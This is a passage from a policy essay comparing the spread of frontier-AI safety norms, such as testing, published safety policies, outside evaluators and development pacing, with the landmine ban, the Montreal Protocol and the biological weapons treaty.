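Karpf objects to who is proposing the norms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published five days after Amodei's essay, he agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and believes Amodei is sincere. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company.

Karpf is most critical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but bank supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf compares them instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the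 pay will eventually apply for one. If the industry's funders pay evaluators enough to prevent this, the evaluators are no longer independent. He also quotes a critic who says that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

METR published an investigation of the incident at OpenAI, so an evaluator without legal powers can still embarrass a company. Karpf's remedy also depends on a government willing to impose it, and the Trump administration was not. Voluntary access can start sooner, and legislators may learn from it what to require. But his objection that a company can revoke the evaluators' authority still stands, because they will matter most when the company has a strong reason to send them away.

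### Money, legislatures and courts

Opponents of AI regulation have used some of the advantages Bloomfield describes. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to help candidates who favor light regulation and defeat those who don't. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Brockman later signed the White House accord for OpenAI, which suggests that he objects less to the norms than to legislators enforcing them.

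Federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, would do more damage. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of preemption argue that companies, especially small ones, can't follow fifty different sets of rules. That is a good argument for a single national standard, but a ban without one would remove companies' duties under state law without replacing them. California's law is the main reason American companies have to publish safety policies, so the norm of publishing them is most at risk.

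Resistance also came from consumers on September 18, 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The subscribers claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers then get less for their money. American courts usually require evidence of an actual agreement, so executives who merely say similar things have a reasonable defense. But in a norm cascade, companies publicly follow one another's example, and the plaintiffs treat that behavior as a sign of conspiracy, so company lawyers may well advise executives to say less.

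Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. In November, most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies cooperate on testing, publishing and outside scrutiny, though a company can also take these steps alone. An agreement to limit the speed of AI development is much closer to what the law prohibits.

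### Which disputes threaten the norms?

| Opponents | View of testing, publishing and outside scrutiny | View of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Those who think the danger is speculative | Mostly in favor | Reject it |
| Those who fear losing to China | Mostly in favor, if it doesn't slow companies down | Accept it in principle, but not yet |
| Those who fear losing AI's benefits | Divided over the cost | Mostly reject it |
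| Those who think extinction talk is a distraction | In favor, if present harms count too | Suspicious of the motive |
| Those who distrust companies as authors | In favor, if governments enforce it | In favor, if governments set the pace |

Most disputes over the first three norms are about how to apply them: what to test for, how much to publish, and who should pay the evaluators. These disputes should make the norms clearer, as long as companies don't treat each unsettled detail as a reason to wait.

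Many opponents of pacing deny that the norm is valid. An opponent who would slow down if China did accepts the norm and disputes only the timing. But this exception could last forever, because there will always be a rival. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) found that norms stay robust under disputes about their application only if those disputes don't become permanent.

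They also found that in recent cases, opponents moved from disputing how a norm applied to disputing whether it was valid, because they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly. This makes Karpf's objection more important than its friendly tone suggests. People who support outside scrutiny but see companies choosing their own examiners may conclude that the whole practice is a sham. Wiener's remedy would be to let those people help write the rules. The whaling case suggests a second remedy, a body that can settle disputes about how a norm applies. The EU's AI Office is the closest to such a body, but only for models offered in Europe. No comparable body can decide whether an American company's safeguards are lagging.

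### Signs of a reversal

Granovetter's model can also run backward. If each company keeps a promise only while enough rivals keep theirs, one departure can trigger the next, and a norm that spread in months could disappear as quickly. Executives who endorsed the norm only to fit in would probably abandon it first.

Recognizing a reversal is not straightforward. As *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes, scholars measure a norm's strength by its place in law, by compliance or by what people say about it, and often reach competing conclusions. A rise in breaches alone would be weak evidence. These signs would be stronger:

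- A company that skips a safety test says that such tests are pointless, where it would once have made an excuse.
- Rivals, researchers and officials notice a breach and don't criticize it.
- A company openly withdraws from a commitment, as several countries have withdrawn from the landmine treaty, and others soon cite its example.
- Companies keep the word and change its meaning, so that "testing" comes to mean checking that a product works.
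- Congress overrides state laws on frontier AI without putting a national standard in their place.

The norm of publishing a safety policy has survived one setback. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon still published their first safety frameworks the following month, as they had promised in Seoul. Pacing has not faced a comparable test, because no frontier company has yet slowed down enough for anyone to notice if it returned to full speed.

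## What does the campaign against landmines show?

The ban on antipersonnel landmines is a standard example of a norm cascade, though the cascade has partly reversed since 2025. An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive that soldiers bury or scatter. It goes off when somebody steps on it, possibly a farmer or a child years after the war has ended. Armies had relied on these mines for more than a century, yet within about five years of the start of an organized campaign, most countries had signed a treaty to give them up.

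### From six organizations to 122 governments

In October 1992, six human rights, medical and mine-clearing organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, with the American activist Jody Williams as coordinator. They wanted a complete ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose surgeons treated many people wounded by mines, called for a ban in 1994. Governments took its support seriously because it is neutral in wars and rarely campaigns against a particular weapon.

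Governments first took up the question under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any country can block a decision. The heaviest users of mines would not agree to a ban, so the talks produced only modest limits. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments and 24 observers at a conference in Ottawa. At the close, he invited them to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). He was relying on small and middle-sized countries that already agreed with one another and worked closely with the campaigners. When negotiators met in Oslo to settle the text, they could decide disputed points by a two-thirds vote, so a single government could no longer stop them.

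*Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998) explains how campaigners changed governments' minds about a weapon their armies wanted to keep. They created public concern with photographs of amputees and counts of the dead. In January 1997, Princess Diana walked through a minefield in Angola in front of television cameras. The campaigners also worked as a network, so a group in one country could quickly get evidence from another and learn which governments had been persuaded.

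Another technique, which Price calls "grafting", is to attach a new norm to an older one. The laws of war already required soldiers to distinguish between fighters and civilians, which a buried mine can't do. Governments had also banned poison gas, so outlawing an entire class of weapon had a precedent.

Campaigners also reversed the burden of proof. Normally, anyone who wants to ban a weapon has to show that armies can manage without it. The campaigners instead asked each government to explain publicly why its need for mines justified the harm to civilians, and many officials had no good answer. A 1996 study for the Red Cross looked at past wars and found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome.

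According to Price, some governments joined because campaigners had persuaded their leaders, and others because they wanted to be the kind of country that joins. In the staged model, the first is roughly the motive of early adopters and the second that of late adopters.

Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point in May 1997, when 60 countries, about a third of the total, supported a ban. They mistakenly write that 124 states ratified the treaty that December. Representatives of 122 countries signed it in Ottawa on December 3 and 4, but only three countries ratified it then, according to Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*. Countries that sign declare an intention, but the treaty binds them only after they ratify it. Poland, for example, signed in 1997 and ratified in 2012. Even so, enough countries ratified for the treaty to take effect in March 1999,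 faster than any multilateral arms treaty before it.

Support doubled in seven months, as one would expect in a cascade, but peer pressure was only part of the reason. Axworthy had set a date, and a deadline makes governments decide at about the same time whatever their motives. Many signatories had also never made or used mines, so they gave up little by signing.

France and Britain both produced mines, so they gave something up when they came out in support of the ban in mid-1997. Finnemore and Sikkink think their support may well have helped to set off the cascade. But both countries had just elected new governments, so domestic politics explains their timing at least as well as the example of other countries does. South Africa's support mattered because, under Nelson Mandela, the country had great moral standing, especially with other African governments.

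The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. President Clinton had been an early champion of a ban, but the negotiators in Oslo refused his request for an exception for South Korea, where American commanders counted on mines to slow an invasion from the north.

### Restraint, then withdrawal

Members of the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The number of countries with land contaminated by antipersonnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024.

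Some countries that rejected the treaty also changed their behavior. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) notes that the United States used the banned mines only once in the treaty's first 25 years, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new ones, gave none to other countries until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and paid more than any other government to clear old minefields. Some of this restraint was easy because the United States had little use for mines in the wars it fought in those years. But clearing other countries' minefields brought no military advantage, so the norm probably had some influence.

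Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made mines seem necessary again to five of Russia's neighbors. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on June 27, 2025, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the last of the five left in February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

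All five had joined late, between 2003 and 2012. If late adopters join mainly to fit in, we would expect them to leave first, which is consistent with what happened. Geography also explains the departures, because all five countries border Russia, which is probably why they hesitated to join. So far, no country without a Russian border has left, and 162 countries remain in the treaty.

In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty until the end of the war, but the treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country at war can't complete a withdrawal. As of August 2026, Ukraine had not formally tried to withdraw, according to Mine Action Review's *Anti personnel mines*. UN News (2025) reported signs that Ukraine had used new mines, some of them apparently dropped by drones. The Ukrainian government says that Russia, which never joined, has gained an unfair advantage from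 using mines on a massive scale. This excuse is evidence of a norm, because Ukraine doesn't argue that mines are acceptable in general.

American officials have moved in the opposite direction. For years they justified Korea as an exception to US limits on using landmines. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits and left the decision to commanders, so officials no longer need to justify that exception.

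The norm is weaker than it was, but the remaining members still object when others abandon the ban. At their meeting that same month, they rejected Ukraine's suspension and expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too mild. Other delegations said they understood the departing countries' fears.

Casualty figures are a poor guide to the strength of the norm against landmines. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. About half were in Myanmar and Syria. In Myanmar, mines are laid both by the army, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not bind, and by the militias fighting it. In Syria, many of the victims were civilians returning home after the war to land where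 explosives had lain for some time.

### The same method against autonomous weapons

Some of the same organizations soon applied the method to cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often fail to explode and then act like mines. Governments adopted a treaty banning them in 2008. According to MAG, a mine-clearing charity, the landmine ban inspired that treaty. In 2012, Human Rights Watch and other groups formed the Stop Killer Robots coalition to campaign against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Jody Williams helped found the coalition.

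A few scientists and philosophers had started the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, before the coalition existed, but attracted little support. Charli Carpenter, who studies how activists choose their causes, followed this case in her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014). She found that a few well-connected organizations, including Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross, largely determine which causes the rest take up. These organizations consider how serious a problem is, but also whether it fits their mandate, who is already promoting it and whether a campaign could win. A serious problem can therefore go without a campaign for years because no leading organization adopts it.

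Advocates concerned about AI risk mostly avoided these gatekeepers because their donors paid for new organizations. This let them start early, but it probably also left them without the local branches and experienced campaigners that the landmine campaign could call on in dozens of countries.

The new coalition had to dramatize injuries that had not happened yet. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down students. The campaigners also grafted their norm onto the laws of war, arguing that a person must make the decision to kill. They won over many governments. By November 2026, 98 states supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA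 resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a higher count for a nonbinding General Assembly resolution.

Support from a third of all countries does not seem to be enough to tip a norm, since the push for legal rules on AI weapons passed that share long ago without succeeding. The talks have spent more than ten years in the CCW, the forum that Canada abandoned over landmines, where one determined opponent can block any majority. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the CCW's November conference in Geneva. A majority had come to negotiate a binding protocol. During the night "protocol" became "instrument", and by 3:30 in the morning "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. The final text, which Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called "an empty agreement",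 gives an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft something by consensus and leaves open whether it will be binding.

Voting rules are only part of the explanation. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) lists conditions that help campaigns on security: uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, ample resources and strategic partners. Stop Killer Robots had partners and found a new way to frame the issue, but the governments that mattered most had little uncertainty about policy. Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms, so neither has accepted the burden of proof. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that autonomous weapons are already in use in Ukraine and several other wars, which gives armies a growing reason to resist.

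Løvold concludes that governments wanting real rules must now look outside the CCW. They could probably agree on a clear ban among themselves, as they did in 1997, but it would not cover the American and Russian arsenals.

### What carries over to AI

Advocates of action on extreme AI risk have no victims to photograph. This makes their campaign harder but not hopeless, since governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had fielded them. But being blinded is much easier to imagine than losing control of an AI system. The public does respond when AI has identifiable victims, as it did after the suicides linked to chatbots. Campaigners could use such cases to win support for testing and outside scrutiny, though the resulting rules might have little to do with catastrophe.

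They also lack a clear object to ban. An inspector can count the mines in a warehouse, but a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker, so banning it as dangerous would also take it away from the engineers. Of the four candidate norms, publishing a safety policy is closest to the mine ban in clarity, and pacing is furthest from it.

Military value probably matters most. Governments gave up mines when their generals could do without them, and the five that left the treaty did so when that changed. Frontier AI is already valuable to armies and to the companies that sell it, and will probably become more so. A pacing norm would therefore face pressure from the start that the mine ban met only after a quarter of a century.

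Members of the landmine treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines, so a frightened government had to choose between full compliance and leaving. An agreement to pace AI development might keep more members if it let them speed up when a rival did. Amodei's proposal to tie the slowdown to the democracies' lead works this way, but members could always invoke the exception.

The mine ban did a great deal of good even without the leading powers, because a country that clears its fields and destroys its stocks protects its own people whatever Russia does. Testing and outside scrutiny of AI models can also do some good without full participation, since a company that examines its own model makes that model safer. Pacing AI development has almost no such benefit, because a single holdout can defeat its purpose.

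Canada's route is therefore open for some AI norms but not others. A group of willing governments could write stricter rules than the 91 signatories in New Delhi agreed to, and could refuse to let companies sell untested models in their markets. The landmine coalition had no such leverage over the countries that stayed out. But this leverage would cover only what companies sell in those markets. A company could still train a dangerous model at home and use it to build the next one.

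## What does the protection of the ozone layer show?

The governments that agreed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer had leverage that the landmine coalition lacked. They could stop trading ozone-damaging chemicals with any country that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The main chemicals damaging it were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they are cheap, don't burn and are hardly toxic.

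### From a warning to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, though nobody had yet measured any loss. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction, and can repeat the cycle thousands of times.

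Some governments and companies acted on the prediction alone. Within about a year, Oregon banned CFC sprays and Johnson Wax, a large American maker of aerosol cans, stopped using CFCs in its sprays, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*. The US government banned most CFC sprays by October 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Other governments did much less, and the example of these four had not started a cascade by 1984. The European Community settled for a 30 percent cut in aerosol use, and growing demand for CFCs in other products had pushed world production past its old peak by that year.

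Scientists' forecasts had meanwhile become less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16 percent in 1979 and at only 2 to 4 percent in 1984. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to limit any chemicals. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported an Antarctic ozone hole, which no forecast had included. Springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 percent.

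Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. Industrial countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Soon afterwards, researchers who had flown instruments into the hole reported high levels of reactive chlorine where the ozone was missing. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. The last country ratified the protocol in 2009.

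The treaty has worked. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers it, says countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that UN-backed scientists, in their 2022 assessment, expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures it with NASA, attributes its size to unusual weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

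### Experts or interests?

The political scientist Peter Haas credits a network of experts with helping to protect the ozone layer. In *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992), he calls such a network an epistemic community. Its members have recognized expertise and share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want. They gain influence when politicians face a technical question they can't answer and ask for help. The experts then take up advisory and official posts, where they can keep their policy going after politicians turn to other issues.

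His case study, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992), describes atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who gathered evidence, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both to write their policies. A chart of the network by UCLouvain, a Belgian university, includes Molina, Rowland, Farman and NASA's Robert Watson, as well as Richard Benedick of the State Department, who led the American negotiators. Including Benedick makes the theory harder to test, because if officials count as members once they agree with the scientists, we would expect the network to have influence in government.

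Much of the ozone treaty's history was written by people who took part in it. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, describe their contributors as scientists, diplomats, regulators and activists "intimately involved" in the work. Such people know the details but may overestimate how persuasive they were.

Another explanation is commercial interest. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the science for years but came out in favor of international limits in September 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it expected American regulation anyway, so it had reason to want foreign competitors under the same rules. It could also hope to charge more for substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that the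 problem lent itself to a technological solution, which gave companies a central role. Governments could force firms to look for substitutes, but they depended on the firms to find them.

Commercial interest explains why DuPont was able to change its position on CFCs, but new evidence better explains when it did. The company had dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1981, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it only in 1986, so the story that it had substitutes ready and simply wanted to sell them is too neat. In early March 1988, its chairman still told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

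The United States also stood to gain a great deal. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If only the United States had cut its CFCs, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These figures depend on how one values lives saved over more than a century, but no reasonable change in the method would bring the benefits down to the cost.

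Even so, the American position was not assured. Some of President Reagan's officials tried to weaken it in 1987, and his interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. A government can fail to notice that it has a strong interest in a policy. Haas's experts probably mattered most in showing American officials where their country's interest lay, and the low cost of acting on it also mattered a great deal.

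### How trade limits made joining worthwhile

The Montreal Protocol gave countries reasons to join that had little to do with persuasion. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, together using two thirds of the world's CFCs, had ratified it, so no country would be bound by it alone. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later they also stopped exporting CFCs to those countries and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

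The economist Scott Barrett has argued that such trade limits can create a tipping point, and a small invented example shows how. Take ten identical countries. Joining costs a country 2 units, after subtracting what its own cuts do for its own people. Other countries' cuts benefit it whether it joins or not, so they don't affect its choice. Trade with each of the other nine is worth 1 unit, and members don't trade with outsiders. If k of the other nine have joined, a country that joins them loses 2 + (9 − k), and a country that stays out loses k. Joining is better when

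2 + (9 − k) < k,

which is true once k reaches 6.

| Others that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 | Stay out |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | Stay out |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | Stay out |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | Join |
| 9 | 2 | 9 | Join |

Without trade limits, joining always leaves a country 2 worse off, so none joins. With trade limits, once six countries have joined for whatever reason, the other four are better off joining too. Once all ten have joined, a country that left would save 2 but lose 9. On a graph this would look just like a norm cascade, although no government in this example has changed its mind about ozone or cares what its peers think. South Korea, a growing exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, probably in part because it feared losing markets. The spread of ratification is therefore weak evidence that a norm was spreading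 too.

Payments lower the threshold. If members cover the 2 units, a country is better off joining once five others have. China and India expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy refrigerators and did not want to pay extra for them. In 1990 richer countries created the Multilateral Fund to cover poorer members' costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Governments still argue over the fund. Before their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, an expert panel estimated that poorer countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. Governments settled on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

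Regular scientific review was the third part of the design. Expert panels report at least every four years, and members can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt the new limits, so one government can't block them as it can in the talks on autonomous weapons. The new limits then bind every member without another round of ratification.

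Members have also used this system to address a problem that the substitutes created. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs too, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Some early assumptions have proved wrong. The treaty exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its drafters thought that only 0.5 percent would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate the leakage at about 3.6 percent and find that the use is growing. They calculate that, if nothing changes, ozone over the middle latitudes will recover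 about seven years late.

### Catching the CFC-11 cheats

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the gas's concentration in the air had been falling about half as fast since 2012 as before. Emissions must have risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, probably because somebody was making the gas illegally, and its distribution in the air suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

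The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam makers in China, and many admitted that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used wind models and measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions fell sharply in 2019, to about their level before the rise.

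China treated the factories as offenders and did not claim that the ban had lapsed or that they deserved an exception, which is good evidence of a norm as well as a law. The monitoring deserves less credit, because the cheating went on for about six years before anyone published evidence of it. The researchers could locate it only because they had stations downwind, so a factory in a region without stations might have escaped notice.

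That gap may grow. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the network for tracking ozone's recovery is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At Kigali two months later, governments discussed new stations, mainly for the global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas whose measured emissions don't match what countries report. The Ozone Secretariat says they asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily.

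### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments acted to protect the ozone layer before the proof was complete, and this is the best precedent for AI. They started with a partial cut in ozone-depleting chemicals and scheduled reviews, so they didn't have to settle the science first. Governments could similarly begin by requiring tests and outside scrutiny of AI models and set dates for reconsidering the rules. The International AI Safety Report already gives them a regular summary of the evidence, but they have no agreed limit to tighten when the evidence points to greater risk.

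Both industries are also concentrated. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and an even smaller number build frontier AI, so negotiators know whom they have to win over. Like DuPont, some AI companies have reasons to prefer common rules to being regulated alone. But DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to fall back on.

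Scientists agree less about AI risk than they did about ozone. Molina and Rowland described a chemical process that other scientists could test in a laboratory, and the evidence from Antarctica soon persuaded nearly all specialists. AI researchers still disagree deeply about the chance of catastrophe. Those who worry most favor a policy and have colleagues inside companies and governments, but they only partly fit Haas's definition, because they and the skeptics have no agreed test that would settle the matter. This disagreement is little reason for comfort, because expert forecasts of ozone loss had become less alarming in 1984, just before the evidence from Antarctica arrived.

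The comparison fails most clearly on measurement. CFCs drift across borders, so anyone with the right instrument can detect them in the air, whatever a government reports. An AI company that skips a safety test or secretly speeds up its research leaves no such trace, so outsiders need access to the company itself. Ozone loss was also gradual enough for governments to correct their first treaty several times, but the loss of control that Amodei and others fear might leave no time for a second attempt.

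AI has no good substitute either. A refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, but a company that gives up a more capable model has nothing equally capable to sell. This hinders pacing much more than testing, because a company that tests its model can usually still release it.

Trade limits could help get countries to accept testing and outside scrutiny. Governments could close their markets to untested models and refuse to sell advanced chips to countries whose developers don't accept the rules. As in the example with ten countries, a holdout would lose more as membership grew, provided the members controlled enough of the supply and the customers.

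The tipping point could disappear in an agreement to pace AI development. Suppose that a country outside the agreement gains 1 unit for each member that slows down, because it can overtake that member. This gain cancels its lost trade, so it loses nothing overall by staying out, however many others join, but would still lose at least 2 units by joining. Governments could restore the tipping point only with stronger penalties or larger payments, and they would first have to find out which countries were still racing.

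## What does the ban on biological weapons show?

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons included no way to check who was still making them. Today 189 countries belong to the treaty, and no government openly defends the weapons. But the Soviet Union, which helped write it, ran an enormous secret program while it was a member, and other governments had no firm evidence of the program until a Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

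### From Geneva to the White House

Poison gas killed more than 100,000 people in the First World War. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments agreed not to use gas or "bacteriological methods" in war, but they remained free to develop and stockpile both. The Soviet Union joined in 1928 and began an offensive program the same year. It treated the protocol as a promise not to use these weapons first, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Japan signed the protocol but didn't ratify it, and spread plague in China during the Second World War.

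No country is known to have used biological weapons on that scale since. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, still call the protocol "only a qualified success", because deterrence and technical difficulty may explain the restraint as well as the norm does.

The campaign to ban possession owed much to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who took a summer job at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls touring Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons center, where a colonel told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason not to make it, because few countries could afford nuclear weapons and the United States had no interest in introducing a cheap alternative that anybody could have.

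More than 5,000 other scientists signed a petition that Meselson had encouraged, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), and the Nobel-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote about the danger in his newspaper column. But his friendship with Henry Kissinger helped Meselson most. Kissinger used to eat lunch in the same Harvard building, and in 1969 they ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger, by then President Nixon's national security adviser, asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

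Most norm entrepreneurs dramatize their problem in public, but Meselson says he never published a warning about how terrible biological weapons were, because it might give somebody the idea of making them. He thinks the way to change policy is to approach the most senior officials, but admits that he might not have succeeded without knowing Kissinger.

On November 25, 1969, Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons. He renounced only the first use of lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons.

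### Revulsion or uselessness?

The 1972 treaty declares that using biological weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Revulsion can't explain Nixon's decision by itself, because nerve gas is repugnant too and he kept it for retaliation. The military case for the two weapons differed. In its history of the treaty negotiations, the U.S. Department of State explains that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, so many governments kept some to deter an attack. Biological weapons had few defenders. Meselson says Fort Detrick had great trouble getting any of the armed services to want one, because commanders couldn't predict its effects.

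Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* doubts that the weapons were useless. Secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale, so it calls the renunciation a "(misleading) political message" to persuade poorer countries that biological weapons weren't worth the effort. It adds that critics at home and abroad were attacking the United States for spraying herbicides in Vietnam, which gave Nixon another reason to make a humane gesture. Both accounts could be right, because a weapon can be very deadly and still add little to the power of a country that has hydrogen bombs.

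Nixon's decision about toxins, the poisons that living things produce, helps to separate the motives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using toxins, while the State Department wanted to give them up because keeping them would look bad. In his memo to Kissinger, Meselson discussed the military properties of toxins but also borrowed a line from a *Washington Post* editorial questioning how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Kissinger later told him that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered to Nixon, who didn't care much about toxins. If this is right, concern for reputation decided the question because hardly anything of military value was at stake.

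### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but gave way in March 1971. The final text left out the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Moscow would not consider on-site verification before 1986, according to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019). The American and British governments gave up inspection because a ban without the Soviet Union would have left out a critical state.

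A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In December 1971 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate. China called the treaty a "sham" and did not join until 1984. The treaty took effect in March 1975.

Even with inspectors, breaches would have been hard to prove. The treaty bans biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Vaccine makers have good reasons to grow dangerous microbes, so an inspector would often have to judge the purpose of a laboratory's work.

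### The founding member that cheated

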